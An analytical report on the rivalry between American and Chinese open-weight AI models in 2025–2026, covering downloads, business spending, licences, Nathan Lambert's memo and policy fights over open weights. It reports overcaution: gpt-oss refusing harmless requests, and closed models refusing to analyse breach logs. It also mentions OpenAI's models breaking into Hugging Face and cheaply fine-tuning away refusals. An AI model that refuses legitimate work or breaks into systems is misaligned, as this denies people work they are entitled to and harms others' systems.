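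Companies' own claims need more caution. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). More than three months later, Hugging Face put the number of derivatives at just over 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*). Rai also reports that Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. In January Lambert had still described Meta's Llama as by far the most downloaded Western model family.

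### What businesses use

Business spending gives a different ranking. In September 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion in AI spending. Chinese models received 89% of their companies' spending on open models, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Moonshot's Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Qwen only 3%. Llama led the Western models with 7%.

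Qwen therefore dominates downloads but accounts for little of the spending, while the opposite is true of Kimi. One reason is that the survey measured spending, and companies can run small Qwen models on their own machines without paying Alibaba. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, for example, has adapted Qwen into an in-house model for reviewing documents, work it previously gave to Anthropic's Claude.

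Open models are still a small part of the market. *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that they made up about 19% of the surveyed companies' usage but only 4% of their spending on models. Their share of spending is smaller because open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with about $0.70 for closed ones. Nolan cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that 6.1% of businesses buying AI in July 2026 paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Spending on OpenAI and Anthropic had not fallen.

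Reports disagree about how much American companies on OpenRouter use Chinese models. In July 2026, *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, put the Chinese share of their tokens at about 58%, while another article on the same site, 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*, gave a peak of 46%. Both figures are far above what Ramp's data would suggest for business in general, but OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model.

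### Why American models lost ground

In the memo Lambert blames Llama's restrictive licence, the small number of American releases and the lack of American laboratories besides Meta. He also stresses offering a wide range of sizes. He does not mention the complaint that safety training makes American models refuse harmless requests. By January 2026 he thought the main reason was that Chinese open models were the smartest available, and that licences, sizes, documentation and contact with developers were secondary.

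The timing does not quite fit that explanation. Qwen's share of derivatives took off with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, three months before any Chinese open model led on Arena. Most people were also downloading models far too small to top a leaderboard. Alibaba's early advantage more likely came from good models in many sizes, and the lead on Arena then helped DeepSeek and later Kimi.

Licences probably mattered less, since Llama had its best year under restrictive terms, though permissive ones may still have helped Chinese developers catch up. Stanford researchers, whose analysis The Decoder covers in *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development*, note that earlier Chinese models limited commercial use and that the current flagships use Apache 2.0 or MIT, a change they regard as a deliberate attempt to speed adoption.

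The number of Chinese laboratories explains little of China's lead in downloads, because nearly all of that lead belongs to Alibaba. Lambert wrote that the newer developers' adoption looks "like a rounding error". The number of laboratories explains more of China's lead in performance and on OpenRouter, where several Chinese companies have held first place at different times. The memo asks for several large clusters, but if the aim is to win back downloads and derivatives, one American company that released a full range of model sizes as often as Alibaba does might achieve more than several laboratories that each release one large model.

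Alibaba's frequent releases probably also mattered. The Qwen3 family alone has 66 models, and most of the growth went to Qwen. Meta and Google released few open models in the year to March 2026, but each kept about 10% of new derivatives, so some developers were still building on the older American models.

Hugging Face's Clement Delangue, who signed the memo, offers another explanation. He said in August 2026 that American laboratories were building in silos (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). That fits Lambert's complaint that American laboratories had retreated from publishing, although Delangue's company benefits when laboratories share more.

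Price is a common explanation for the business figures. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by 许 says Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This price gap explains why a company would leave a closed American model, but not why it would choose a Chinese open model over an American open model, which is also free to download.

### gpt-oss and the question of refusals

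OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released the day after the memo, are a useful test of whether heavy safety training puts users off. OpenAI wrote in the *gpt-oss model card* that safety was "foundational", because attackers could fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals and OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it was released. OpenAI also filtered the training data for safety, as Willison notes in his favourable review, *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*.

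But early users complained that the larger model refused harmless requests and spent much of its written reasoning checking them against OpenAI's policy. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* argued that post-training had left the model's general abilities "deep-fried" and predicted that it would be hard to fine-tune.

After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads and a RAM of about 20, so heavy safety training clearly does not prevent an American model from spreading widely. In a passage reproduced by PodRocket, Lambert attributes the success of gpt-oss and two later American families to good benchmark scores, an American developer and a truly permissive licence, without mentioning refusals. OpenAI's fame must also have helped. Nobody can tell how many more people would have used a version that refused less, because OpenAI did not release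 one.

The prediction about fine-tuning has held up better. At the end of 2025, the two gpt-oss models drew about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's or all of Mistral's. Yet Lambert's list of the five organisations whose models people fine-tuned most included DeepSeek and Mistral but not OpenAI. Gpt-oss also received at most 4% of businesses' spending on open models, since Chinese models and Llama together took 96% in Menlo's survey.

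Safety training may not be the cause, however. Lambert writes that researchers have also struggled to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, partly because of the models' design and the available software. Qwen still leads in derivatives despite these difficulties.

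## American releases, new money and the dispute over safety, August 2025 to December 2026

Ten days after Lambert published the memo, Ai2 won a large grant to build fully open models for scientists. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, over five years. Such awards take much longer than that to arrange, so the memo did not cause this one. The grant comes to about $30 million a year, much less than Lambert wanted. If Ai2 spent all of it on chips at $2 an hour each, it could run about 1,700 continuously, roughly a sixth of the 10,000 the memo called for.

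### What American developers released

Ai2 released Olmo 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence in November 2025. The largest version has 32 billion parameters. The ATOM Project added a list of American developers to its memo that month, and in it called Olmo 3 the best fully open language model ever made. Lambert still worked at Ai2, so this was partly praise for his own team. The list also included Stanford's Marin project, which had released a fully open base model with 30 billion parameters.

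In the memo, Lambert describes Meta as competing alone against five Chinese laboratories, but the list added to it counts roughly 20 American laboratories releasing high-quality models, about as many as in China. The list attributes the American laboratories' weaker impact to their smaller models and more restrictive licences.

In January 2026 Arcee, a start-up, released Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. Arcee said it trained the model in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and spent about $20 million on the whole effort. The B300 is much faster than the H100, but Arcee still built a model of the size Lambert had asked for at a fraction of his budget.

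Reflection AI had far more money and took longer. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including Nvidia. In *6 months to live for open models*, published the following July, Lambert (2026) quoted a press report that Reflection had yet to launch a public model. He suggested that the company might have to release an "okay, but not frontier" one to save its business. Reflection introduced Beam on 5 October 2026.

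Nvidia also trains its own models, the Nemotron family, and in November 2025 ATOM called the company arguably the leading American open developer since Llama 4. Nvidia announced the latest version, Nemotron 4 Super, on 1 December 2026. Lambert attributes Nvidia's interest in open models to commercial motives, since a few big customers that dominated AI could design their own chips and cut into its profits. But he thinks the company depends heavily on its chief executive, Jensen Huang. When Huang resigned in November, Lambert called it "a major setback" for American open models. By 2 December, *Podcast #21* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) had a segment headed "Jensen's blip".

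Google and Meta both loosened their licences in 2026, after their earlier terms had put developers off. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Meta returned to open models with Muse Glimmer, also under Apache 2.0, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the return to the rising cost of running AI and to business customers who want control. Muse Spark Open has stricter terms than Glimmer. According to Lambert, companies that serve the model to others need a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold, and the licence requires the words "Built with Muse".

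Thinking Machines, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI executives, released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026. It was the best American open-weight model until 1 December, when Amazon released Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters. Brand said that no one had expected it, because Amazon had closed its laboratory for advanced AI in July. Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model they could control and were worried about long-term dependence on China.

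That reason is close to Lambert's argument, but it is also an ordinary commercial one. Neither Amazon's explanation nor the account of Meta's return mentions the memo.

| Model | Developer | Parameters, in billions | Licence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 32 | Apache 2.0 | fully open |
| Marin | Stanford | 30 | Apache 2.0 | fully open |
| Gemma 4 | Google | up to 31 | Apache 2.0 | open-weight |
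| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 120 | Nvidia's own | weights and much of the data |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 400 | Apache 2.0 | open-weight |
| Ergo | Amazon | about 1,000 | revenue share, with limits on use | open-weight |

Ergo is larger than DeepSeek V3, but the fully open models are much smaller. Olmo 3 and Marin have about a twentieth as many parameters as V3. In his October 2026 Harvard lecture, Lambert listed the fully open models that matter for research. The newest was Olmo 3, which was then eleven months old. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases from around the world and found that none included the full data recipe.

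Olmo 3 and DeepSeek's V3 differ much less in computing than in parameter count. Olmo 3 uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each word, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Ai2's final training run also took about half as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's. So Ai2 could probably afford one run on V3's scale, but the experiments needed to make it worthwhile would cost several times more.

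### The Chinese models they compete with

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as approaching the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro in October.

Lambert gave rough scores for the newest models on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, with Amazon's Ergo at about 38, K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s. Ergo had therefore passed GLM-5.3, a Chinese model about three months old, and come within a few points of K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, which is much bigger. Benchmarks do not determine which model people will prefer, and K3.1 Pro had a mixed reception despite what Lambert (2026) called "incredible benchmarks" in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*.

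Closed models remained ahead. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, they held the top four places on an earlier version of the index and open models held the next four. Mozilla also cites an average lag of about four months between the best closed models and the best open ones.

The memo did not anticipate that some developers would adopt more restrictive licences. Lambert had praised Chinese developers for their simple, permissive terms, but Kimi K3 now has the same $20 million threshold as Muse Spark Open, and GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Gemma 4 and Trinity Large have more permissive licences than either, but Ergo's takes a share of revenue. Lambert said on the podcast that he did not know whether such licences were earning their developers anything, which he considered crucial to whether the American releases would last. If they are, licensees would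 be paying for open models, but without the permissive terms he wanted.

### Lambert's later work and views

In a post he recorded for his podcast on 2 June 2026, Lambert announced that he was leaving Ai2. He said he wanted to explain how the leading models are changing, create a "vibrant and diverse" open ecosystem, and build institutions to support both. He prepared testimony for Congress in September and became an adviser to Arcee, which gives him a stake in one of the companies he writes about. On 2 October he introduced Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for "the open science of frontier AI", although he had told readers in August 2025 that he was not starting an organisation.

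Lambert had also lowered his expectations. In the memo, he wanted American open models to be the best in the world. By February 2026, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), he thought by far the most likely outcome was that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He was surprised that the gap was not growing, given how much more Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could spend. He also suspected that public benchmarks made open models look closer than they were, because developers find it easier to tune a model to a public test than to the work customers pay for.

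He wrote that open models could still overtake closed ones through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training or a way to merge specialised models built by different groups. Otherwise, he expected them to have influence through research and the slow spread of AI around the world. He called some of his excitement about the frontier "a bit misguided". He saw unmet demand for small, cheap models that do one repetitive task well, and expected the crowded market to push many developers into niches.

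This is a better case for the project than the one in the memo. A scientist can study how training data shapes a model using one that is six months old, provided the data is available. But this argument depends more on full openness and less on size than the memo's does, and the American releases of 2026 have mostly been large rather than fully open.

### The risk the memo leaves out

In the memo, Lambert worries about what Chinese models might do to American users but says almost nothing about what people might do with a powerful American model once anyone can download it. A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw the model. It gives up these controls when it releases the weights, and users can then fine-tune away the model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of doing this to one Chinese model at a few thousand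 dollars of computing. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues more generally that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, depend on bad actors not having the weights.

The safety dispute reached the White House in mid-2026. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability, and open models were only months behind. On 19 June, Lambert and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argued in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that open source supports education, innovation and competition, and that openness makes models safer because more people can find and fix faults.

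Lambert and Xu's safety argument relies too much on a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers can read source code, find the faulty line and send everyone a fix. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and fixing a dangerous ability does not remove it from copies that attackers already have. Lambert and Xu do accept that open models near the frontier need watching.

Lambert went further on 12 July, writing that he expected the government, within six months, to ban or indefinitely delay open models above roughly the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. Unless China imposed the same ban, he wrote, criminals would still download the models and only law-abiding users would lose them. He hoped an American company would release a model as capable as the Chinese ones, so that officials would stop treating open models as a Chinese problem.

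Lambert accused Anthropic of leading the campaign against Chinese models for its own benefit, and called the campaign "regulatory capture". Anthropic had complained that Chinese developers were distilling Claude on a large scale, meaning that they trained their own models on its answers. Lambert thought the campaign would in practice lead to a ban on nearly all Chinese open models in the United States and hurt the many American businesses built on them.

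### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 appeared a few days later, and the administration reportedly considered banning Chinese open models. On 24 July Huang publicised Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions. More than 250 organisations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Arcee, Reflection and Lambert's own company, Interconnects AI. Anthropic and Ai2 are not on the list.

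The signatories concede that modified versions of an open model are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can be breached too. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to deal with unlawful distillation through targeted laws. Their requests overlap with Lambert's programme, but the letter is about open weights, and they do not ask companies to publish their training data.

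Many signatories also stood to gain. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that companies such as the coding platform Replit want cheaper models to build on. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

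Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression, whether or not it released the weights. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open-weight models were riskier in this respect, wherever they came from. But he saw no use in stopping American businesses from running open-weight models, since bad actors were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

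He proposed three measures instead:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling;
- deter large-scale distillation;
- require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

Amodei and Lambert thus reject a ban on use for much the same reason. They differ over distillation, where the choice of remedy matters a great deal. Axios reported that the administration was considering sanctions on the Chinese laboratories. If sanctions made their models unusable in America, the effect would be close to the ban that Amodei says he does not support.

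Amodei and Lambert also disagree about who gains when everyone has a powerful model. Amodei doubts that defenders necessarily benefit more than attackers, and his strongest example is biology. An attacker might need only a capable model and common materials to make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when all goes well. Lambert's replies do little to answer the biology objection because they are mainly about software, where defenders can often issue a fix within days.

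Thinking Machines took a middle course. In July it published "A Safe Path to Open Weights", which Lambert recommends as a clear account of how to release powerful models while taking safety seriously. It did not sign the letter but was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days later to promote open models for defence, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

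Amodei's tests matter more to Lambert's project than a ban on Chinese models would. An American open model that trails the Chinese ones adds little risk, because attackers can already download something better. That argument would no longer hold if the project succeeded and the most capable open model were American. If such a model failed a safety test, its developer would have to decide whether to publish it, and Lambert's memo does not address that decision.

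### Evidence from the autumn

Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. By then GLM-5.3 was available. The House committee's report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. On 6 October Lambert wrote that more than a month had passed since the model's release with little public sign of harm, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April.

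A wave of serious software flaws, which people called "Black October", followed. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being "nervous about it". He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software. He cited the research group Epoch AI, which had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to lure people to the site, and Lambert stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

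The House committee describes a case in which criminals completed all the steps. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are better evidence of harm than the published flaws, many of which defenders found and fixed, but they do not show that the attacker needed an open model.

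Open models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open ones that it could run itself. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders have more people and more chips than attackers, and can check their software before releasing it. Google and Microsoft do have that advantage, but it is much smaller for a hospital that runs old software and has nobody to update it.

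### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. It covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor "at the price and performance the market demands". They titled their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

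This is Lambert's diagnosis, although he and the chairs disagree about Chinese models. The chairs call reliance on them a security risk, and Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs caution American companies against using them. Lambert wants Americans to remain free to use Chinese models but to prefer something better.

The chairs compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The comparison holds in one respect, because companies adapt and rename models until nobody knows where they came from. But replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment, and the chairs themselves estimate that it would take months. Their warning that Chinese models could become unavailable is more convincing, because Chinese licences are becoming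 stricter and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

Ergo arrived eleven days later and partly filled the gap the chairs had described. The chairs pledged no money in their report, and they urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The main federal move that Brand and Lambert discussed on 2 December was a Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips, a loophole that lets Chinese developers rent computing power they are not allowed to buy.
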